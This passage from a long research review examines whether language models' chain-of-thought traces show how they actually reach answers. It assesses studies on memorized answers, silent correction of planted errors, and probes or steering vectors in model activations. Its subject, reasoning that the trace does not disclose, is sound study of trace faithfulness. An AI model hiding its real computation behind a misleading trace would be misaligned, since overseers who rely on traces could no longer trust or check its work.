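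The three milder instructions support this better than the strictest one. The strictest lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, but 3.4 of those points came from answers with sound derivations. Nearly all of the loss in sound answers came from Claude, whose share of sound solutions fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. When Claude only had to avoid a list of shortcuts, its share rose to 44.3%, so it could solve some of the problems it gave up on under the strictest instruction.

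The rates at which models declined to answer suggest the same thing. When Ren and colleagues explained the grading rule, models declined 13.1% of the problems but lost only 1.7 points of accuracy, so most of the answers they gave up were probably wrong. With the strictest instruction, they declined 22.5% and lost 8.2 points, a loss equal to more than a third of the problems declined. In physics, where shortcuts had rarely led to correct answers, the share of sound solutions fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

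On medium-difficulty problems, some of the instructions raised the share of sound solutions, from 51.9% to 56.2% in mathematics and from 52.4% to 64.3% in chemistry. The chemistry result is based on only 42 solutions, so the increase amounts to five more sound ones. On these problems, at least some of the models' shortcuts had replaced derivations the models could have written. A model that reaches a correct answer by a shortcut may therefore still be able to solve the problem without it.

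A more basic objection to using this experiment as a test of hidden competence is that, like any check of the trace, it doesn't count hidden computation. A model that can't write down the steps it carries out in its activations must either decline or give a solution that the judges will probably flag as a shortcut. Either way, the measured share of sound solutions stays the same, as it would if the model had been guessing.

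## Was the answer remembered?

Changing the options can't expose a model that has memorized the answer itself. A model that has memorized that Janet makes $18 a day will pick $18 from any list that includes it and write $18 when there is no list. Researchers who suspect recall have to change the problem, use one the model can't have seen, or search the training data for the original problem.

### Answers, templates and general knowledge

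In exact recall, the model has stored the answer to one particular problem. It may instead have stored only a template, such as "eggs laid, minus eggs used, times the price". A template works with new numbers, but the model still has to do the arithmetic, and it gives the wrong answer if the problem is changed so that Janet also has to pay for feed. General knowledge, such as how to subtract, also comes from training, but using it doesn't count as recall.

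Nwadike and colleagues make a related distinction about benchmarks that have leaked into training data. A model can reproduce the answers if it was trained on the test questions themselves, but it still has to do some work to answer them if it saw only similar questions. However, they argue that after 10,000 questions in the style of GSM8K, answering the next one may take little more than completing a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory.

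We can't infer from exact recall whether a model can solve other problems. A memorized template works on every problem that fits it, so knowing one is a limited kind of competence. Some questions can only be answered by recall. In one example from Nwadike and colleagues, the task is to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and nobody could derive "appeal to ignorance" from the question.

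### Answering with no trace

Mang and colleagues tested whether recall could explain miracle steps, where a correct result appears in a solution without any derivation. They made their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model give only a final answer to each problem, and collected its 64 most likely answers using beam search, which extends many possible answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. They counted a problem as a success if the correct answer was among the 64.

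The success rate ranged from 33% to 73%, depending on the benchmark. It was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solutions. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 different guesses picked uniformly at random would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

Mang and colleagues argue for memorization by ruling out the alternatives. They say the problems aren't just easy, because even with a trace the model solves fewer than 20% of problems like those from AIME and OlympiadBench on a single attempt. However, 90 of their 170 problems came from two easier sources, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. They also say that rough estimation should fail more often on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas, but that success rates were comparable across benchmarks. Those rates ranged from 33% to 73%, though, so they could have differed widely between benchmarks.

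They are right that the 64 candidates don't look like naive guesses, which is their strongest argument, but the candidates do look like informed guesses. One AIME problem is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can win a game, and the answer is 809. The printed candidates include 506, 1012 and 1518, which are a quarter, a half and three-quarters of 2,024, and the near misses 807, 808 and 810. Another problem is about a triangle inscribed in a circle of radius 13, and the answer is 468. Of the 13 candidates printed for it, 12 are multiples of 13. There are only 76 positive multiples of 13 below 1,000, so 64 different guesses among them would include the right one 84% of the time.

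Nine of the 39 candidates printed for three AIME problems are above 999, so they can't be AIME answers. A model that had memorized the answer should also put it at or near the top of its list, but this test gives the 64th candidate the same credit as the first.

Hidden computation would produce much the same pattern. A model that can silently work out part of a solution should do especially well on problems where it wrote the correct result without showing a derivation. The higher success rate for miracle steps therefore fits recall, informed guessing and hidden computation.

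That higher rate is also uncertain. Annotators found only 21 miracle steps, so the difference between 83% and 63% is about four problems. A group of that size with a true rate of 63% would show a rate that high by chance roughly one time in 15. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorization is only a correlation.

Separate evidence suggests that models like this one saw some of the problems in training. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives Qwen3-4B a contamination score of 45.9% on MATH, compared with 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older and smaller model. This makes recall more plausible, but it doesn't show that the model used a stored answer in any particular solution.

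### The same problem with new numbers

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds the control that the miracle-step experiment lacks. Both experiments make models answer without a trace, but this one compares each original problem with a version that has different numbers, where a memorized answer to the original doesn't help. One original problem asks how many pages each book has on average if six books make a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. In the new version, five notebooks make a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270.

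They tested two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models on GSM8K and MATH problems that the models' developers had confirmed using in training. For comparison, they used GSM1K, a set of similar grade-school problems released after both models' training cutoffs. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without a reasoning trace.

| Model and problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
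|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Changing the numbers made a large difference on problems from the training data and little or no difference on GSM1K. This is good evidence of recall, because the GSM1K result shows that new numbers don't by themselves make such problems harder.

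Recall explains only part of the success. Qwen2.5-Math lost 18 of its 49 points on MATH when the problems were changed, but it still solved 31% of the changed problems with a single answer and no trace, far more than blind guessing would achieve. The model must have been computing something, or at least narrowing the range of answers very effectively.

This weakens the argument that miracle steps come from memory. If one Qwen model can answer 31% of changed problems correctly on its first try, another could easily have the right answer among 64 candidates for a third or more of its problems, even with no stored answers. The models and problems differ, so the comparison is rough. A better test would repeat the 64-candidate experiment with new numbers in the problems and check whether the rate falls further for miracle-step problems than for the others.

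Lan and colleagues also found that writing a trace hides recall. When the models could reason first, they did equally well on the original and changed problems. As the researchers removed more of the reasoning, the gap between the scores on the two sets widened. A model that scores well with traces may therefore still have stored answers it can use when its reasoning fails.

They summarize each comparison with a "contamination confidence" score. If p is the probability of seeing such a large gap by chance, the score is

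C = B / (1 + B), where B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p),

for p below about 0.37, and 0.5 otherwise. At p = 0.01, B is about 8 and C is 0.89. B is the most that the p-value could favor contamination, so C is an upper limit. It also doesn't measure how much the model has memorized. On the original problems, DeepSeek-Math's 8-point gap on GSM8K scores 0.993 and its 17-point gap on MATH scores 1.000. With enough problems, even a small gap would score close to 1.

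These scores describe a whole benchmark. For a single answer, the strongest evidence of memorization is that the model gives the *old* answer to the new problem, such as 160 pages for the notebooks. A different wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because a model that computes silently also makes mistakes. A correct answer to the new problem suggests that the model doesn't need the stored answer, but it may still have used it on the original problem.

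*ReverseMath* (2026) takes another approach, generating pairs of problems that share a setting but ask for different quantities. In Janet's case, the new problem could give her earnings and ask how many eggs the ducks laid. This would also test whether a model has only a template, since "eggs laid, minus eggs used, times the price" no longer gives the answer directly.

### New and private problems

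A model can't remember the answer to a problem that didn't exist when its training ended. But new problems may be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model remembered the old answers.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *LUMOS* how hard such comparisons are to interpret. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so they could check which problems the models had trained on. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, with a trace, for versions trained by reinforcement learning. MetaMath is a set of math problems from the training data, and GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K-style problems with new names and numbers.

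| Problems | In the training data? | 7B model | 13B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training set | Yes | 80.2% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| MetaMath | Yes | 66.6% | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K, test set | No | 74.3% | 81.0% | 87.6% |
| GSM1K | No | 66.6% | 74.9% | 82.4% |
| GSM-Symbolic | No | 65.7% | 76.5% | 83.4% |

All three models had trained on MetaMath but not on the GSM8K test set, yet they did worse on MetaMath. Ye and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than exposure in this kind of reasoning. The models also did 5 to 8 points worse on GSM1K than on the GSM8K test set, though both sets count as unseen. GSM1K may be slightly harder, or practice on the GSM8K training set may have taught the models that benchmark's style. The GSM8K test set may also have leaked in a form the search missed.

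Synthetic problems avoid some of this uncertainty because researchers can generate as many as they like and keep them private. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, built RandomCalculation, a set of random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. With the standard chat format, Qwen2.5 models became gradually less accurate as the number of steps rose. A model that computes its answers would show this pattern, because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

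They also used the set to investigate a strange result. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, had noticeably raised its accuracy on MATH-500. On RandomCalculation, correct rewards reliably improved accuracy, but random rewards did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers, though they acknowledge that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the answer format. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in many ways other than being new, so this comparison isolates the effect of memorization less well than comparing two versions of the same problem would.

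Most RandomCalculation answers are long decimals, which rules out blind guessing as well as exact recall. Even so, such problems can have shortcuts. One example is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which equals 8586.00036544592. A model that ignores the complicated middle term gets 45² + 81² = 8586. The training reward depends on how close the answer is, so 8586 would earn about 0.9998 out of 1. A strict comparison with the exact decimal would reject it.

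### Finishing a truncated question

Wu and colleagues also tested directly for memorization by giving models only the beginning of a problem. One MATH-500 prompt stops after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact original wording, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then reasoned to the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the prompt with a different question.

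The table shows results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Model and benchmark | Rest of the question restored exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math restored 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. When the models saw 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math restored 17% of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama restored 10%. Some endings are easy to predict, so a match is stronger evidence of memorization when more of the text is missing.

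The model restored more than half of the MATH-500 questions from their first 60%, which is hard to explain unless it remembered them. Once it has written out the rest of a question, it can solve the problem in the normal way, as it may have done in the 2²⁴ example, so the 53.6% is not an estimate of how many answers it recalled. The test can also record a lucky hit, as when Llama got one AIME 2025 problem right through faulty reasoning, which Wu and colleagues describe as an accident.

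A model's failure to complete a problem's text doesn't rule out that it recalled the answer. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each problem and let it try 16 completions. The rate at which it reached the correct answer fell from 39% on the original MATH problems to 19% on reworded ones. But when it saw whole problems and had to answer without a reasoning trace, rewording lowered its accuracy only from 49% to 43%. A model can therefore still connect a problem to a memorized answer when rewording keeps it from completing the text.

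*Structural Chain-of-Thought* reports a contamination score of 0.0% for GSM8K+, a slightly altered version of GSM8K, and treats this as confirmation that the models had memorized the original text. That may be true, but a model could still recognize an altered problem and recall its answer, so the score does not rule out remembered answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no contamination test to be consistently reliable across types of leak, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

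### Searching the training data

If the developer has published the training data, researchers can also search it for the problem and its answer. Finding both shows that the model had a chance to memorize the answer, but not that it did so or that it used the memorized answer this time. Not finding them is inconclusive because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, searches for exact text miss paraphrases.

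A model may remember a fact that appears only once in its training data. Ye and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about people, places and other subjects that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's training data. The 7B model was right 54% of the time and the 32B model 68%, against 25% for guessing. On subjects that appear often, the figures were 87% and 92%.

But chance is too low a baseline. Ye and colleagues also asked about events after the models' release. They excluded any question that one of three OLMo 2 models had answered correctly in 11 attempts without options. The 32B model still chose the right option about 44% of the time, probably by making informed guesses from the options. As evidence for recall of rare facts, the 68% score is therefore better compared with 44% than with the 25% expected by chance, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways too.

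### Memory at a single token

An answer may be new even if parts of it come from memory. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces STIM, a method for checking each token of a trace for memorization. It compares the probability the model assigns to each possible next token with how often that token appears in similar contexts in the training data.

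For one position in the trace, STIM takes the model's 20 likeliest next tokens. To measure the influence of the immediately preceding words, it counts how often each of the 20 follows those words in the training data. The local score is the rank correlation

ρ(model's probabilities, frequencies in the training data).

A score of 1 means the model ranks the 20 candidates in exactly the same order as their frequencies, and a score near 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. A long-range score instead counts how often each candidate occurs together with the five most influential words of the question. A mid-range score does the same with words the model has already written.

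In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often "pitanga" appears in a list of fruits, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, the mid-range score was 0.24 and the long-range score was 0.03. This suggests that "5" came from a common phrase rather than from the list.

Li and colleagues applied STIM to the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. On GSM8K problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. One of the three scores is always highest, even if all are low, so this doesn't mean local memory caused 67% of the errors. With only 20 candidates, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

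The scores do help locate errors. In the faulty steps of GSM8K solutions, the highest-scoring token was wrong in 45.5% of cases, compared with 15.8% for a token picked at random. Across all four tasks in the study, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%.

But a high score doesn't mean that a token is wrong. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, where familiar phrases usually fit and help. The pattern reversed on problems with unusual numbers or formats, where familiar phrases can mislead.

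When a correct answer follows a broken trace, a high score at the answer token would suggest that the model was following a common pattern in its training data. It wouldn't establish exact recall, because frequent answers are also good guesses, and a model that calculates 2 + 2 will also produce a very frequent continuation. A low score wouldn't rule out recall, because a problem that appears only once in the training data barely affects the counts. The method also requires public, searchable training data, which most widely used models don't have.

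### Do models hold on to answers or to reasoning?

A model that has seen both a problem's answer and its solution might rely more on one than the other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* with 158 Chinese puzzles, each a familiar question with a small change that alters the answer. One puzzle is how many corners a square has after one side is removed. The reference answer is four, but models tended to give five, the usual answer to a better-known puzzle about cutting off a corner. They seem to be recalling an answer or template that no longer fits.

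The researchers then added different amounts of help to the prompt. They tested ten models in two conditions, with no help and with only the answer, and five of those models in the other conditions.

| Help in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 84.75% |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 76.96% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.85% |
| Reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.46% |
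| None | 28.17% |

They also gave the five models help that was partly or entirely wrong. Accuracy was 56.58% with the right answer and the wrong reasoning, 41.39% with the wrong answer and the right reasoning, and 8.10% when both were wrong. The models varied a lot in how much they favored the answer over the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.56% when only the answer was right and 25.32% when only the reasoning was right, while one version of Grok 3 mini scored 55.06% and 51.90%.

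The team concludes that models' memories are tied mainly to answers rather than patterns of reasoning. But the answers were in the prompt, so the experiment measures how models use an answer they can see, not one they have stored. Using a supplied answer is also sensible when nothing in the prompt suggests it is wrong. The reasoning helped too, raising accuracy from about 28% to 46% even with every sentence that revealed the answer removed.

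When the prompt contained the correct answer, the models' average accuracy tripled, but they explicitly referred to that answer in only about 20% of cases. A model can therefore rely heavily on an answer it already has without mentioning it in its solution. If the same is true of memorized answers, a trace that shows no sign of recall is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out.

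## Can a model correct a written error without writing the correction?

A model that neither guessed nor remembered an answer may have corrected its own error without mentioning it. Natural examples are hard to collect because nobody knows in advance where an error will occur, so researchers use error injection. They insert a false step such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a trace, let the model continue, and score the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately. They know which answer follows from the error ($20 in Janet's case), so a model that answers $18 must have departed from the trace somewhere.

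### Earlier experiments with edited traces

Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, changed numbers in reasoning traces and found that models sometimes seemed to ignore parts of the traces. Larger models apparently did this more often. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a language model rewrote one sentence of a trace to include a mistake, then a 175-billion-parameter model wrote the rest of the trace and answered a multiple-choice question. Its answer changed roughly half the time on algebra problems, but about 7% of the time on easy grade-school science questions.

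An answer can stay the same even if the model didn't correct the error. The same model got 96% of the easy science questions right with no trace, so it hardly needed the sentence the researchers had altered. Answer options can also hide an error. In one example, the planted mistake led the model to 6%, which wasn't an option, and it chose 4.67%. The original answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer, so if the model had picked the closest option, its answer would have stayed the same even though it had followed the mistake.

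Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using word problems without answer options. They took correct solutions from three models, changed one number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Annotators then checked whether each correct answer came with a visible correction, which could be a comment about the mistake, a repeated calculation, or the right value written directly after the wrong one. The table shows results for GSM8K.

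| Model | Number raised by | Correct answer | With a visible correction | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

Some silent corrections require no calculation. In one problem, a 10-acre farm produces 5 tons of grapes per acre. Yee and colleagues changed the 5 to a 7 in the trace, but the model still multiplied 10 by 5. It could have copied the 5 from the question.

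A model can also correct an error in one place and keep its consequences in another. In a problem about three girls' money, Yee and colleagues changed the second girl's $125 to $123 in two places. The model used $123 to work out that the third girl had $173. It then went back to $125 for the total and answered $398 instead of $400.

The text around an error also affects how often models recover from it. When the wrong number appeared twice instead of once, GPT-4's share of correct answers on GSM8K fell from 79% to 26%. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters before the error with random ones, Claude's share rose from 70% to 99%, almost entirely without visible corrections. The typos contained no information about the right number, so they probably made Claude rely less on the trace.

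Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and silent corrections have distinct mechanisms, because the same change often affected them differently. But an answer can't count as both, so more visible corrections leave fewer answers that could count as silent. A similar pattern could arise if a single process finds the right value and a separate tendency determines whether the model mentions the error.

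### Planted errors in reasoning models

Phan and colleagues tested newer models that write a trace and then a separate response for the user. They used Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace, made an error at the first plausible calculation and stopped. The tested model continued the trace and wrote its response, and a small grading model checked the conclusions of both the trace and the response.

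The distilled models corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6% of GSM8K cases. But they gave the right answer after an uncorrected trace in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH-500. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction.

Qwen3-4B corrected more errors within the trace (42.7% on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500), which left fewer for the response to fix. It gave the right answer after an uncorrected trace in 20.1% of GSM8K cases. For MATH-500, the figure is 10.8% in the paper's main text but 5.8% in its appendix.

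Phan and colleagues repeated the experiment in several versions to test other explanations. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer after a wrong trace. The problems come from GSM8K, except in the second row, which uses new problems based on GSM8K.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 14B | R1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| New problems with the same structure | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
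| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Response must open with "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |
| Trace ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

The new problems test whether the models remembered the answers. GPT-5 changed the names, numbers and setting of each problem, so Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges. He collects 30, keeps 6 to eat and 8 for juice, and sells the rest for $1 each, making $16. The models can't have memorized these answers, so the high rates rule out exact recall as the main explanation, though the models could still be using a memorized template. Qwen3-4B's rate more than doubled, which suggests the new problems also differ in some other way.

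Hiding the question was meant to test whether the models ignore the trace and solve the problem from scratch. The rates fell but stayed high for the larger models. But Janet's trace still mentions the 16 eggs, the 3 for breakfast, the 4 for muffins and the $2 price, so a model can solve the problem again from the trace alone. The result shows that the larger models can use correct information from a broken trace, but not that they correct its error without redoing the work.

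The required opening isn't enough to answer the question either. In the printed example, the 32B model's response starts with "Based on my thinking above", then adds 3 and 4 again and gets 7.

The last row of the table suggests that the models often solve the problem again. When the trace ended right after the error, the 14B and 32B models did about as well as when they had written out a complete wrong solution. The rest of the wrong solution therefore seems to have had little effect on their responses.

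### Is the correction really unwritten?

In every version of Janet's problem that Phan and colleagues print, the response states that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs are left, and that she makes $18. The 32B model's response to the unaltered problem also goes through all the steps. This model seems to habitually solve the problem twice, once in the trace and once in the response. In these examples, the model writes the correction in the response, after the trace, and doesn't comment on the earlier mistake.

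Phan and colleagues don't count how many responses redo the calculation, so we don't know how many corrections were never written. We also don't know whether the model noticed its error. A model that writes "3 + 4 =" will normally continue with 7, whether or not it has noticed an earlier 6. In the "Wait" version, the 32B model wrote that something didn't seem right, checked its work, and arrived at $20 again, but its response gave $18.

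We can test whether the written work matters by preventing the model from writing any. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. The traces were for four-option questions from GPQA Diamond. The second model either had to give a letter immediately or could continue reasoning first.

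| Share of the trace provided | Correct when answering at once | Correct after more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% to 34.1% | 42.9% to 68.1% |
| 80% | 16.4% to 24.6% | 25.5% to 50.3% |

The ranges cover different pairs of models. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time, so the immediate answers show little sign that the models corrected the error without writing the correction. When they had to answer immediately after most of the wrong trace, the models did no better than chance. They recovered far more often when they could write before answering.

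These questions are much harder than GSM8K, and a model can't silently correct a mistake on a question it couldn't answer silently. The closest evidence for easier problems comes from Lan and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter models answered only 16% to 30% of grade-school problems correctly without a trace. The models in Phan and colleagues' experiment therefore probably relied heavily on their written response to correct the mistakes. Having the models give only a number after the wrong trace would test this directly.

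It is also hard to get a model to check reasoning without solving the problem. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether a piece of reasoning was helpful and told them not to solve the question. In initial tests, the models still tended to solve it.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues argue that the models do detect the error internally, and they looked for evidence in the activations. They collected two runs for each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. One had a correct trace, the other had a planted error and a wrong trace, and both ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations at a given layer over all the words of the final response. The critique vector is the average difference between the paired runs:

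v = average of (activations after the wrong trace − activations after the correct trace).

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell the two kinds of run apart. Given one random run of each kind, the probe scored the run with the planted error higher at least 99.6% of the time on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

But only one of the two runs follows a trace with an error in it, so the probe may detect the faulty text, or the conflict between the trace and the response, instead of a correction. On GSM8K, it separated the runs well from the earliest layers onward, which would be surprising if it depended on a complex process of error correction.

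To test whether the probe detects recovery or only faulty text, Phan and colleagues applied it to runs in which the model never recovered from the planted error. The probe labeled 64% to 68% of these runs as recoveries, compared with at least 98% of real recoveries. They describe the 64% to 68% rate as close to the 50% that a random classifier would produce, and conclude that the probe detects recovery. But a probe that detected only recovery should label almost none of the failed runs as recoveries, and one that detected only faulty text should label almost all of them as recoveries. A rate of about two-thirds suggests that the probe responds to both.

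They then trained a new probe to separate successful from failed recoveries. It ranked a successful run above a failed one 89% to 99% of the time on GSM8K and 86% to 96% on MATH-500. Both kinds of run followed a planted error, so the mere presence of one can't explain these results. However, the probe read activations from the response itself, where a successful run contains the right calculation and a failed one doesn't. It could have picked up that difference instead of an earlier, silent detection of the error.

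Phan and colleagues translated the vector into the words it makes more likely. These included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" for the 32B model. The words are consistent with a process that looks for errors, but also with a response that contradicts the text before it.

Steering provides better evidence that the vector affects how models behave. Phan and colleagues added the vector to a model's activations while it was writing, or subtracted it:

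new activations = old activations + αv,

where α is positive to add the vector and negative to subtract it. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added, and slightly above 50% with it subtracted. On two tests of finding errors in other solutions, adding the vector improved all four models by 1 to 7 points, and subtracting it made all four worse. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

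The vector therefore influences how critically a model checks its work, but that influence doesn't show that the checking is hidden. In one example, a girl receives $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the planted error puts the total at $30. With the vector added, the model wrote that 5 × 8 is "actually 40, not 30", which is an ordinary written correction. Phan and colleagues steered the model at every step, so the higher accuracy could come from more corrections in the trace, the response, or both.

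The effect on ordinary problems is less clear. Phan and colleagues describe consistent gains, but adding the vector lowered the 14B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.3% to 70.3%, and subtracting it raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 by 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30. It is also unclear why Qwen3-4B, without steering, scored 57.7% on GSM8K in this experiment and 96% in another part of the paper, since both used unaltered problems.

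### Errors the models make themselves

The mismatch almost disappears without planted errors. When Phan and colleagues ran the same models on the original problems, at most 1.9% of all runs had a right answer after a wrong trace. That figure understates how often models recover from a wrong trace, because most runs didn't have one. The table shows the rates for GSM8K both ways. The last column is a minimum because a few models' traces corrected the planted error.

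| Model | Wrong trace, of all runs | Wrong trace but right answer, of all runs | Right answer, of runs with a wrong trace | Same rate with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% | At least 35% |
| R1, 8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% | At least 55% |
| R1, 14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% | At least 77% |
| R1, 32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% | At least 74% |

Natural recoveries are rare. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 1.9% is about 25 runs, and the other models had about 3 to 7 each. On MATH-500, one model had two, one had one, and two had none. With so few cases, a few mistakes by the grading model could change the rates considerably.

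Phan and colleagues conclude that the models don't use their critique ability unless someone plants an error. A simpler explanation is that natural errors occur on problems that are hard for the model. Suppose a model reliably solves 95 of 100 problems and always writes a second solution in its response. Its natural errors will all be on the other five problems, where the second attempt will probably fail too. But if researchers plant an error in all 100 traces, the second attempt can succeed on 95 of them. The same habit would then produce almost no recoveries from natural errors and a very high recovery rate from planted ones.

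Planted errors lower accuracy, so the second attempt isn't fully independent of the first. The 32B model answered 94.5% of the original GSM8K problems correctly, but at most about 80% of those with a planted error. Qwen3-4B fell from 96% to about 63%, even though it corrected the error within its trace more often than the other models did.

These experiments show that a model can answer correctly despite a wrong trace, and that when the error is simple arithmetic, the answer needn't be a guess. They are much weaker evidence about the natural cases in harder mathematics. A model can correct 3 + 4 = 6 by redoing the sum, but the Putnam solution that dismissed every n ≥ 2 after one failed example lacked a proof, which redoing a sum can't supply.

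### The search for restoration errors

A restoration error is a mistake a model makes in one step and silently corrects in a later step or the final answer. Arcuschin and colleagues took the term from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) and searched for natural examples in five models that don't produce a separate reasoning trace, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model about 23,000 problems from GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the solutions that had correct final answers in several rounds.

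The search flagged 0% to 0.12% of the correct solutions on GSM8K, 0.44% to 2.07% on MATH, and 0.22% to 2.14% on MMLU. Arcuschin and colleagues report no evidence of restoration errors beyond those likely due to contamination, meaning the models had probably seen the problems in training. They add that a better search might still find some.

The printed examples suggest that there are alternative explanations besides memory. In one problem, a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left. GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y for the number left, which is wrong, and two steps later wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140. The error could be a slip of notation. In another example, Claude first concluded that an actress must leave 9 minutes before her co-star arrives. In the next step, it added her 16-minute drive to the 5-minute gap between their arrivals and got the correct answer, 21. As in Janet's case, the trace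 includes the new calculation but doesn't acknowledge the earlier error.

Some flags look like grading mistakes. In one problem, the difference between the prices of an orange and a pear equals the price of a banana. DeepSeek-V3 worked out that the orange costs $30 and the pear $90, got −$60 for the banana, and wrote that it would use $60 because a price can't be negative. The grader marked this as a major error, but $60 is the difference between the two prices.

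The evidence for contamination is also indirect. Arcuschin and colleagues show that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recall details of old Putnam problems, but this search used five other models and problems from a different source. Rerunning the flagged problems with new numbers would show whether the correct answers depended on memory.

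## Can the missing computation be found inside the model?

Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a model doesn't depend on a stored answer, but not how it reached the new answer. If a model silently computed that Janet uses 7 eggs and has 9 left, those numbers should be somewhere in its activations. Researchers look for them with probes (small classifiers trained on activations) and methods that turn activations into words.

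Finding the final answer inside the model before the trace begins is weak evidence of hidden computation, because the model may have remembered or guessed it. The intermediate values are more informative. If the 7 and the 9 are readable, and each appears before the value that depends on it, hidden computation becomes more likely, since neither a guess nor a stored answer needs them.

### Reading values from activations

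Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used probes in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* to study problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", where the model has to find B = 5 before it can find A = 6.

To build a probe for B, they ran the model on 10,000 problems of this form and recorded its activations at one layer and one token. These activations are a long list of numbers, h. The probe gives each digit from 0 to 9 a score,

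scores = Wh + c,

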